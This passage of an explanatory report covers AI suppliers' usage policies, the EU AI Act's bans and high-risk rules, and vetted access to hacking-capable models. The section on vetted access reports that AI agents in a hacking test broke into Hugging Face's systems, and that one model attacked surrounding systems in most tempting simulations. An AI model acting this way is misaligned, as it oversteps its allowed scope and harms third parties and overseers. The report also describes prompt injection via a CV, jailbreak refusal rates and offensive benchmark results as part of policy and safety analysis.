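OpenAI would also require human review of the ranking, but it is stricter about the social media version. Its policy forbids evaluating people on their social behaviour or personal traits, with no exception for consent, whereas under Anthropic's policy the rating could become a conditional use if applicants were told about it. OpenAI's ban might even cover an ordinary ranking, since reliability is a personal trait, but the same policy allows housing decisions that a human has reviewed. The policy does not explain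 how these two rules fit together.

### Excluding children

Some exclusions depend on the user's age. Anthropic does not let under-18s use its own consumer apps, but its *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) allowed other organisations to build products for minors, such as tutoring tools, if they added safety features and disclosed the use of AI. OpenAI admits teenagers but forbids uses that would expose them to content such as graphic violence or sexual roleplay. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 but still let them make things like stories and videos. An age limit works only if the supplier can tell who is a child. Children can enter a false date of birth, while checking everyone's identity documents would burden adults and create a store of sensitive data.

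### From reviewing applications to monitoring customers

OpenAI used to look at what its customers were building before they launched it. The changelog of OpenAI's policy shows how this ended:

- In February 2021 OpenAI made clear that it did not permit tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts.
- In March 2021 it added detailed case-by-case requirements.
- In March 2022 it reorganised the rules under the name "App Review".
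- On 25 October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval after they had submitted an application.
- On 9 November 2022 it dropped registration altogether and said it would monitor for violations with automated and manual methods.

Three weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Reviewing each product by hand could hardly have kept up with the demand that followed.

A review before launch lets the supplier ask about things that don't appear in the requests, such as who checks the tenant-screening tool's rankings and what applicants learn about them. But a customer can lie on the form or change the product after approval. Monitoring shows what customers actually send, although by then the tool may already have harmed someone.

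In November 2026 OpenAI began requiring approval again for resellers of direct access and wrote its existing approval rules for police and security agencies into the policy. There are far fewer of these customers than ordinary developers, and a mistake with one of them could affect many people, so reviewing them individually is more practical.

### Warnings, suspensions and appeals

If Anthropic suspects a breach, it can warn the customer, slow or limit access, or suspend or close the account. Rijo notes that the warning and the limit are new in the November policy. OpenAI lists loss of access and "other penalties", and lets customers appeal. Anthropic does not treat a blocked answer by itself as a violation, so a false alarm from its filters does not put an honest customer in breach.

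Anthropic has also lowered the threshold for acting. Under the June 2024 and September 2025 versions of the policy, it could act "if we learn that you have violated" the policy, but now it can act "if we suspect that you may have violated" it.

In the invented example of the spying accounts, an account showing three suspicious patterns had about a 44% chance of belonging to a spy. If Anthropic suspended 1,000 such accounts, it would stop about 440 spies and cut off about 560 honest customers. If it waited until it was sure, the spies could keep spying in the meantime. A temporary limit would harm honest customers less, so it would be easier to justify on suspicion alone. A warning would harm them even less, but it may prompt a spy to open another account.

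The new wording may not change much in practice. Suppliers usually have to infer who is behind an account, and Anthropic says the updates mostly clarify existing rules. But a customer who loses access will find it harder to argue that Anthropic broke its own policy, because the new wording covers suspicions that turn out to be wrong.

Since July, Anthropic has been able to ask some users to prove their identity with a selfie and a scan of a passport or driving licence, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). A spokesperson said this applied to a small group whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. The check can help a customer Anthropic has mistaken for a child or for someone it has already banned. It would not help a security tester much, because a passport doesn't show that the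 owner of a computer system agreed to the test.

Neither policy sets a deadline for deciding an appeal or provides for an independent reviewer. A correct decision after three weeks may come too late for a company whose product runs on the model.

### Evidence on enforcement

Research on usage policies has mostly compared their wording. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) examined the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. The number and type varied widely between developers, so a product that one supplier accepted could break another's rules. Many of those policies have since changed, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on elections and sexual content still differ enough for this to happen.

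Counting rules does not show whether anyone enforces them, and suppliers publish little that would. Anthropic has published one useful figure, on elections. For Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the company analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. Requests that broke its election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations. If that share applies to the whole sample, the number is

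250,000 × 0.00002 = 5.

A count of five could easily have been two or ten by chance. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, so roughly 1 in 250 of those were violations.

This figure measures how often people ask for forbidden help, but not how often Claude refused or what happened to their accounts. It probably misses some organised abuse that looks harmless in a single conversation.

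Published cases show that suppliers act on violations, but not what share of violations they catch. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts from Russia that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and found a website full of copied academic work. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

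Independent researchers could estimate that share by sending forbidden requests and counting how many got through. But OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without its permission. The companies have a reason for these rules, since an attacker could claim to be a researcher, but the rules mean that outsiders may need a company's permission to test its enforcement.

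### When the supplier keeps no record

All of this enforcement depends on the model running on computers the supplier controls. Once customers can download a model's weights (its parameters), the supplier no longer sees their requests and cannot cut off their access. Customers can run the model without the supplier's filters and retrain it to stop refusing. If the supplier later discovers a dangerous flaw, it cannot fix the copies that people already have. It can still forbid uses in the licence, but it can sue only the violators it manages to find.

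A supplier can also be unable to track customers' activity over time on its own service. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that many banks, hospitals and other companies with sensitive data want zero data retention, under which the supplier discards requests and answers after analysing them. Filters can still block a single dangerous request, but investigators have no history in which to spot a task split into small pieces, or a sudden change in how a key is used after it is stolen.

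When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it introduced a requirement to keep all traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, even where it had earlier agreed to keep nothing, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic promised not to train on the data and to log any access by its staff. Companies objected that the requirement made it hard to use the models with sensitive information, and Anthropic dropped it in September, as Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

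Its replacement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls, where Anthropic's automated systems can still check them for misuse. The Stack notes that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn, and gave eligible customers zero retention in the meantime.

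Anthropic's system sends its alerts to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. This works well when a key has been stolen, because the company that owns the key wants to know and can check whether its own staff sent the requests. But a customer that is itself breaking the rules, such as a firm using Claude to spy on its workers, would receive the warning about itself and could ignore it.

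### Private companies and public rules

Both companies forbid some uses that are legal in many places. OpenAI forbids real-money gambling and even honest political campaigning, and Anthropic forbids erotic fiction. Critics can reasonably ask why two companies should make such decisions for millions of people who did not elect them.

A supplier can quickly change what it forbids, as Anthropic has done with politics. In 2024 it banned using Claude to promote a candidate, a party or a position. In September 2025 it allowed political writing but still banned targeting individual voters. In November 2026 it dropped that blanket ban. There were good reasons to loosen the original rule, which users had complained also blocked policy research and civic education. But campaigns can now use Claude to tailor messages to individual voters, who had no say in the change.

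Customers have little say in these policies. Anthropic published its new policy 35 days before it took effect, and OpenAI published its own 30 days before, which is little time for a company that has to redesign a product.

One reply is that a business may decide what it sells. A printer can turn down a campaign leaflet, and the campaign can go to another printer. The reply is fairly convincing while suppliers' rules differ, since a campaign that OpenAI turns away can use Claude. It is less convincing if the few companies with the strongest models all forbid the same thing, because customers would have no comparable alternative.

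Suppliers can also act when lawmakers don't, as Amazon did on police use of face recognition. Anthropic says it consults policymakers, outside experts and civil society groups on its policies, but it does not have to follow their advice.

Company rules are weakest for people who are affected by a model but can't choose its supplier, such as a prospective tenant whose letting agent uses one. Anthropic's conditions may protect the tenant more than local law does. But if the agent skips the review they require, the tenant probably has no claim under the policy, though a law could provide one, because the policy is part of an agreement between Anthropic and its customers.

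## What the EU AI Act forbids, and what a supplier's exclusion changes

In the European Union, a supplier's usage policy can affect the supplier's legal duties as well as its customers' contracts. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has strict requirements for systems meant for sensitive uses such as hiring. The supplier's description of a system largely determines what it is meant for.

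The Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. It calls an organisation that uses the system in its work a "deployer". The supplier is usually the provider and the customer is usually the deployer, but a customer can become a provider by changing what the system is for.

A system's intended purpose is the use that its supplier specifies in the instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, the invented fingerprint company sells its service only for access control. If the police used it to investigate crimes, that would be foreseeable misuse, since the company thought of this use and ruled it out. If the company's brochure recommended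 the service to detectives, that use would be part of its intended purpose.

### Ten banned practices

EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the resulting text, in which Article 5 bans ten practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
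- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause such harm
- making realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent
- making child sexual abuse material
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality over time, if this leads to disproportionate treatment or to disadvantages in an unrelated setting
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
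- building face recognition databases by collecting photos indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation
- identifying people live and from a distance in public places for law enforcement, with some exceptions

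The police exceptions cover searches for missing people and abduction victims, imminent threats to life, terrorist threats, and suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand.

Several of the Act's bans are narrower than suppliers' own rules. OpenAI forbids customers from evaluating people on their social behaviour or personal traits at all, while the Act bans this only if it leads to the kinds of unfair treatment it lists.

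### The new ban on sexual images

The bans on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material are new and took effect on 2 December 2026. A supplier breaks them if its system's purpose is to make such material. It also breaks them if the system can foreseeably and repeatably produce the material without significant technical changes, and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse it learns about. Forbidding such material in the terms of use is therefore not enough to comply.

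Grok, as X offered it in early January, would probably have failed this test, because users only had to ask for such images. But the ban on images of adults covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, so it may not cover some of the pictures researchers counted as sexualised, such as those of women in bikinis. It also doesn't apply to most private users, because someone who acts outside any professional activity is not a deployer. Other laws have to cover cases such as a teenager making a fake nude image of a classmate.

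While lawmakers were still negotiating, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that suppliers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text gives such suppliers a defence. Microsoft could have used it against a complaint about Storm-2139, because the group had to get around several filters. But a regulator might have asked whether filters that let through thousands of images were reliable.

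### High-risk uses

The Act allows high-risk uses under strict conditions. According to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, Annex III lists eight areas: employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure, biometrics, policing, migration and the courts. Only specified uses within these areas are high-risk. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery, can also be high-risk.

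A system in one of the eight areas is exempt from the conditions if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts job applications by date could qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, so software that ranks the applicants could not qualify.

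The Act classes police searches of recorded images as high-risk but does not ban them. It will forbid police to arrest someone, or take any other decision that harms them legally, solely on the basis of a match. Osorio's lawsuit in Kentucky alleges that kind of arrest.

The eight areas are also narrower than Anthropic's list of conditional uses. They don't name housing, as that list does, so a tool that ranks prospective tenants may fall outside the high-risk rules.

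### What the supplier of a high-risk system must do

Article 9 requires the supplier to estimate the risks of both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. The supplier must first try to remove or reduce those risks through design, then control any that remain, and give customers the information and training they need. The article covers only risks that design or information can reasonably reduce. One foreseeable misuse of a hiring tool is rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. The supplier could show the reasons for each score and require recruiters to open an application before rejecting it.

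The instructions for use must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that could make it dangerous, including foreseeable misuse. They must also explain how people should oversee the system and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. In 2018, IBM's researchers proposed that suppliers disclose much of this voluntarily. If the fingerprint company's service were high-risk, the Act would require the company to tell its customers that the service works less well on manual labourers.

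Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance. Like NIST's catalogue, it lists evasion, data poisoning and attacks that extract private information. It also lists model flaws and model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with ready-made components used in training.

The general requirement in Article 15 is wide enough to cover prompt injection, although the article does not mention it. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, for example, is an outsider trying to change the output. The Act requires "appropriate" solutions rather than perfect ones, which no supplier could provide because nobody knows how to remove this weakness completely.

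Before selling the system, the supplier must also put it through a conformity assessment (a formal check against these requirements) and register it if the Act requires that.

### How a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 determines who carries these duties when a customer changes a system. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the current wording, which works in steps:

1. A customer becomes the legal provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.
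2. The original supplier is no longer the provider of that particular system.
3. The original supplier must help the new provider comply. The help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing, where these are relevant.
4. The supplier does not owe this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one.

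Read literally, the last step cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original supplier from its role as provider. But the rest of that step's wording mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation, so lawmakers probably meant to remove only those duties.

A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Some free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, and excluding high-risk uses does not exempt a supplier.

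### A job-application screener

Suppose a chain of shops buys access to a general chat assistant and sets it up to read job applications and rank the applicants. What happens next depends on how the assistant's supplier has described it:

| | Excludes high-risk uses in all its materials | Sells it for customer service, with no exclusion | Excludes hiring in its terms but advertises to recruiters |
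|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provider of the screener | The chain | The chain | Probably the supplier |
| Help owed under Article 25 | None under the duty to cooperate | Documentation, known failures and test access | The supplier must make the system comply itself |
| The chain's main task | Comply without that help, or drop the plan | Comply with that help | Follow the instructions and have trained staff oversee the tool |

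In the middle column, the chain has a realistic chance of complying. For example, it can ask the supplier whether the assistant is known to misread foreign qualifications, and test the assistant with the supplier's support. The chain is still responsible for the result and for the instructions its recruiters receive.

If the supplier clearly excludes this use, the chain has the same duties but less information. It could compare the screener's rankings of 1,000 old applications with its recruiters' decisions, but that wouldn't show how the supplier trained the model or which failures the supplier already knew about. Using the screener would probably also breach the chain's contract. A careful employer would choose another supplier, but a careless one might use the screener anyway, and then nobody would have followed the rules meant to protect applicants.

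This case is harder because the Act requires a written agreement. If the supplier forbids the use and therefore refuses to sign, the chain cannot meet that requirement. The Act does not say plainly whether the supplier has then also broken the rule or has only declined to take part.

The last column follows the Commission's draft guidelines, under which the supplier's advertising can outweigh its terms. The chain could still become the provider if it put its own name on the screener or substantially modified it.

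If the chain builds its own screening software on a bare model, rather than adapting a finished assistant, it is the provider from the start because it developed the screener. The model's supplier then has duties under the rules on written agreements and on general-purpose models.

Real cases can involve more companies. A model maker may sell to a software firm, whose product a recruitment agency adapts for an employer. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a study from a regulation research centre, finds that such chains are often far more complex than the roles set out in the Act. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

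### General-purpose models and serious misuse

A supplier of a general-purpose model has duties even if it excludes every high-risk use. It must document how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give this documentation to regulators on request. It must also give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. Both sets of documents must include the acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the supplier forbids. The chain of shops could therefore get some information about the model despite the exclusion, but probably less than a hiring tool requires.

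The supplier must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Suppliers of these models must test them against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A supplier that forbids work on biological weapons must therefore still find out whether its model would help someone who ignored the rule.

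The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that suppliers can use to show compliance, explains this in more detail. Its safety chapter requires signatories to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Signatories must decide before release whether the risks are acceptable and describe their safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

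The Code also requires a supplier to decide who in the company is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. People in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could prevent a company from releasing a powerful model with a safety team too small to test it.

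### Dates, fines and enforcement

Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
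|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for suppliers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for suppliers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two bans on sexual material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the eight areas in Annex III |
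| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

National Law Review reports that the delay expressly covers hiring tools. The chain of shops could therefore start using its screener in November 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. It would have to meet them later only if it significantly changed the screener's design, because the Act largely exempts private organisations' older systems. That gives companies a reason to introduce such tools early and then avoid significant changes, even ones that would make the tools fairer.

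The fine for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the bans. Suppliers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently break their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. For a supplier with a turnover of €20 billion, those percentages are €1.4 billion and €600 million. The Act as adopted in 2024 also capped fines for most breaches of the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3%, but those rules do not yet apply.

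The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). By early December they had been enforcing it for four months, which is little time to complete an investigation. Ofcom had been investigating X for almost eleven months without reaching a decision.

### Can a supplier escape with a sentence in its terms?

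A supplier could forbid high-risk uses, do nothing to stop them and keep collecting fees from employers who use its system to screen job applicants anyway. The employers would then have the legal duties, although the supplier knows far more about the model. The supplier would also avoid the duty to plan for foreseeable misuse, because Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), an exclusion in a supplier's terms does not work if the supplier's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The supplier must state the limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials. If it presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, especially when they are feasible and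 foreseeable.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and thinks it may set a high bar, because many suppliers mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) similarly concludes that broad disclaimers will not work, but adds that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose. An employer's screening of applicants could therefore count as misuse if the supplier properly excluded it, and as intended use otherwise.

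This could cause trouble for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose policies allow hiring decisions with human review. Requiring review does not exclude the use, so regulators could treat the companies' general chat assistants as high-risk. The companies might respond by forbidding such uses in Europe. If they then failed to enforce the ban, applicants would lose the human review that current policies require and gain little.

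The draft is most effective against a supplier that advertises a use it claims to forbid. It is less effective against one that advertises no such use but receives thousands of CVs from a customer and continues to bill for the service. The draft's general principles concern how the supplier presents the system and do not require the supplier to enforce its exclusion. In 2022, while negotiating the original Act, EU governments proposed a stricter rule that would have required suppliers to exclude high-risk uses in good faith and act against misuse they learned about. Article 25 contains no such condition.

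There are good reasons to let suppliers exclude uses. The chain of shops chooses the hiring criteria and decides how much the ranking counts, and the supplier cannot test its assistant for every job. If exclusions had no effect, the supplier might have to meet the requirements for all eight areas before selling an assistant that mostly drafts emails. The supplier also loses sales by excluding a use, because employers who want to obey the law need help that it refuses to give. But employers who use the assistant anyway are likely to be careless, so it seems fair to expect the supplier to look for them. It could at least question a customer that sends it hundreds of CVs a day.

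The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The consultation on the draft ended in July, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

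## Models with strong hacking skills, offered only to vetted customers

A supplier can also decide that a whole model is unsuitable for general sale. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so skilled at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic had never before published a model's safety document without selling the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

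Anthropic and OpenAI now both use verified access for security work. They apply strict filters against hacking by default and loosen them for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

### What Mythos Preview could do

To break into a system through its software, an attacker usually finds a vulnerability, which is a flaw with security consequences, and then writes an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the software's owner never intended. Mythos Preview could do both with little or no human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

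Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to develop exploits than about its ability to find flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could combine the pieces into a complete attack, and that this was a main reason Anthropic restricted its release.

Outside tests supported much of this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Mythos Preview on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of an expert's time. AISI reports that it was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits. But the simulated network was weakly defended, and Help Net Security's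 *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing* points to Anthropic's shortage of computing power as another possible reason for limiting access. Both reasons could apply, and the test results suggest the security concern was more than marketing.

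Anthropic attributes the hacking skills to the model's general ability in programming and reasoning. AISI has seen the same trend across models, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A supplier therefore can't easily leave hacking skills out of a model it wants to sell to programmers.

### Who received it and what they found

Anthropic started with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

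By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Most of the partners' findings were still secret, because publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix would help attackers. Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and agreed about 1,094, or 62.4%. Another 28% were real flaws but less serious. If the unchecked ones are similar, the scan had found about

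6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,900 serious flaws.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they had patched 75, or 14%. Many of the reports were recent, and some patches may have gone uncounted. But several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Restricting the model gave defenders time to fix flaws, but many of them didn't have enough staff to do so.

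### How Fable and Mythos differ

In the May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such models to the public. Eighteen days later it put Fable 5 on general sale with broad filters, while continuing to restrict Mythos 5. This was a quick change, though Anthropic had presumably been testing the filters for some time.

Anyone who can buy Claude can use the Fable models, which pass flagged hacking requests to a weaker model. Customers now get Mythos by joining Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the hacking filters to suit their work. The programme also covers recent Opus and Sonnet models but does not list Fable, so an approved tester would switch to another model for work that Fable blocks.

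The programme had begun by May, but in July it still exempted professionals from filters on Opus and Sonnet only. On 6 October Anthropic added Mythos, divided the programme into three tiers, and moved the original partners to the highest. In six months, access to Mythos had widened from about 50 organisations to any researcher who has a paid account and passes the checks, though individuals can join only the lowest tier.

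### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI began earlier with a weaker model. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August the company offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with looser limits, and expanded Daybreak, its access programme for defenders.

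A few days before, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had disclosed that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. Critical is a level in OpenAI's own risk rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions, in both cases without human guidance:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them.
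- It can invent and carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level of hacking skill and delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards. It still sold the model to the public, releasing GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the same rating, in November. At launch, buyers could use GPT-6 Astra for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but not for writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to allow advanced security work first for a small group of testers and then for defenders approved for access called Daybreak Blue.

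OpenAI sells a Critical model to everyone and relies on safeguards to keep most customers from using its most dangerous skills. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking-related jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring have to catch the rest, about 1 in 12. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. It warned that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to security.

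Anthropic's arrangement differs less than the two product names suggest. Both companies sell a filtered model widely and keep the less filtered version for people they have vetted. The main change since April is that both now trust their filters enough to sell strong models to the public.

Neither company's customer checks protect against a model that attacks something on its own. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI later built a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests run without its usual safeguards, and Astra attempted it in none.

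### The test on a hardened network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, shows the kind of hacking ability these safeguards restrict. The test used a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrator control of a fictional company's research systems.

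GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Twelve successes don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a 78% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of such a run:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05.

The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models devised experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks.

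The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the other main limits. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the outer systems they were supposed to break into first. A real company's security staff might have noticed an intruder during 15 hours of activity.

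The result is therefore closer to what an attacker could do with a stolen copy of Astra, or with a jailbreak that defeated every filter, and doesn't show what an ordinary buyer could do. AISI considers it evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. Another tester, Irregular, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of challenges rated "Hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none rated "Elite".

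### Why vet the customer instead of banning the work

A flat ban works best when few people have a good reason to do what it forbids. Almost nobody needs help making nerve gas, but thousands of people have jobs that involve breaking into computers. A bank's security tester looks for the same flaws as a thief. The tester may also have to write an exploit to find out whether a suspected flaw is harmful, so that the bank knows which flaws to fix first.

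The 2025 spying campaign showed that a supplier can't reliably tell from a request who is asking or whether the system's owner has agreed. To help testers and refuse thieves, it has to check these facts outside the conversation.

Hacking also differs from weapons work because once a defender has found a flaw and users have installed the fix, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them. This is a good reason to give defenders a strong model early, and a flat ban would prevent that.

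A supplier should ban some uses outright, even for vetted customers. According to Cycode, a security company that joined Anthropic's programme, Anthropic still blocks approved customers from work with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment). Approval unlocks only work that has clear defensive uses as well as harmful ones.

### What Anthropic checks

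Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what each tier allows and requires:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
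| Main evidence | Identity, the nature of the work, basic account security | Proof of a real testing team or business, background checks | Authority to test such systems, and work that the middle tier blocks |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm can prove itself with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference.

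Every tier forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, among other things. Customers must normally let Anthropic keep records of their use. They need separate approval to do security work for clients, and they may not yet sell a product that lets clients instruct the model directly. Without that last rule, one approved company could pass its privileges to thousands of unvetted users.

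Under the programme, Anthropic checks customers' identity more thoroughly than their authorisation to test particular systems. An in-house testing team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic doesn't ask to see every approval. A qualified tester could still use the model against a system whose owner never agreed, and Anthropic would have to notice this from the records.

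Customers approved for hacking work still face the biology filters. To have those loosened, researchers apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's vetting in this area goes back to 2025, when it exempted a few users from its weapons filters after checking whether their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. Information security matters especially in biology, because protecting a population against a leaked method takes longer than patching a browser.

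### Defenders without the right papers

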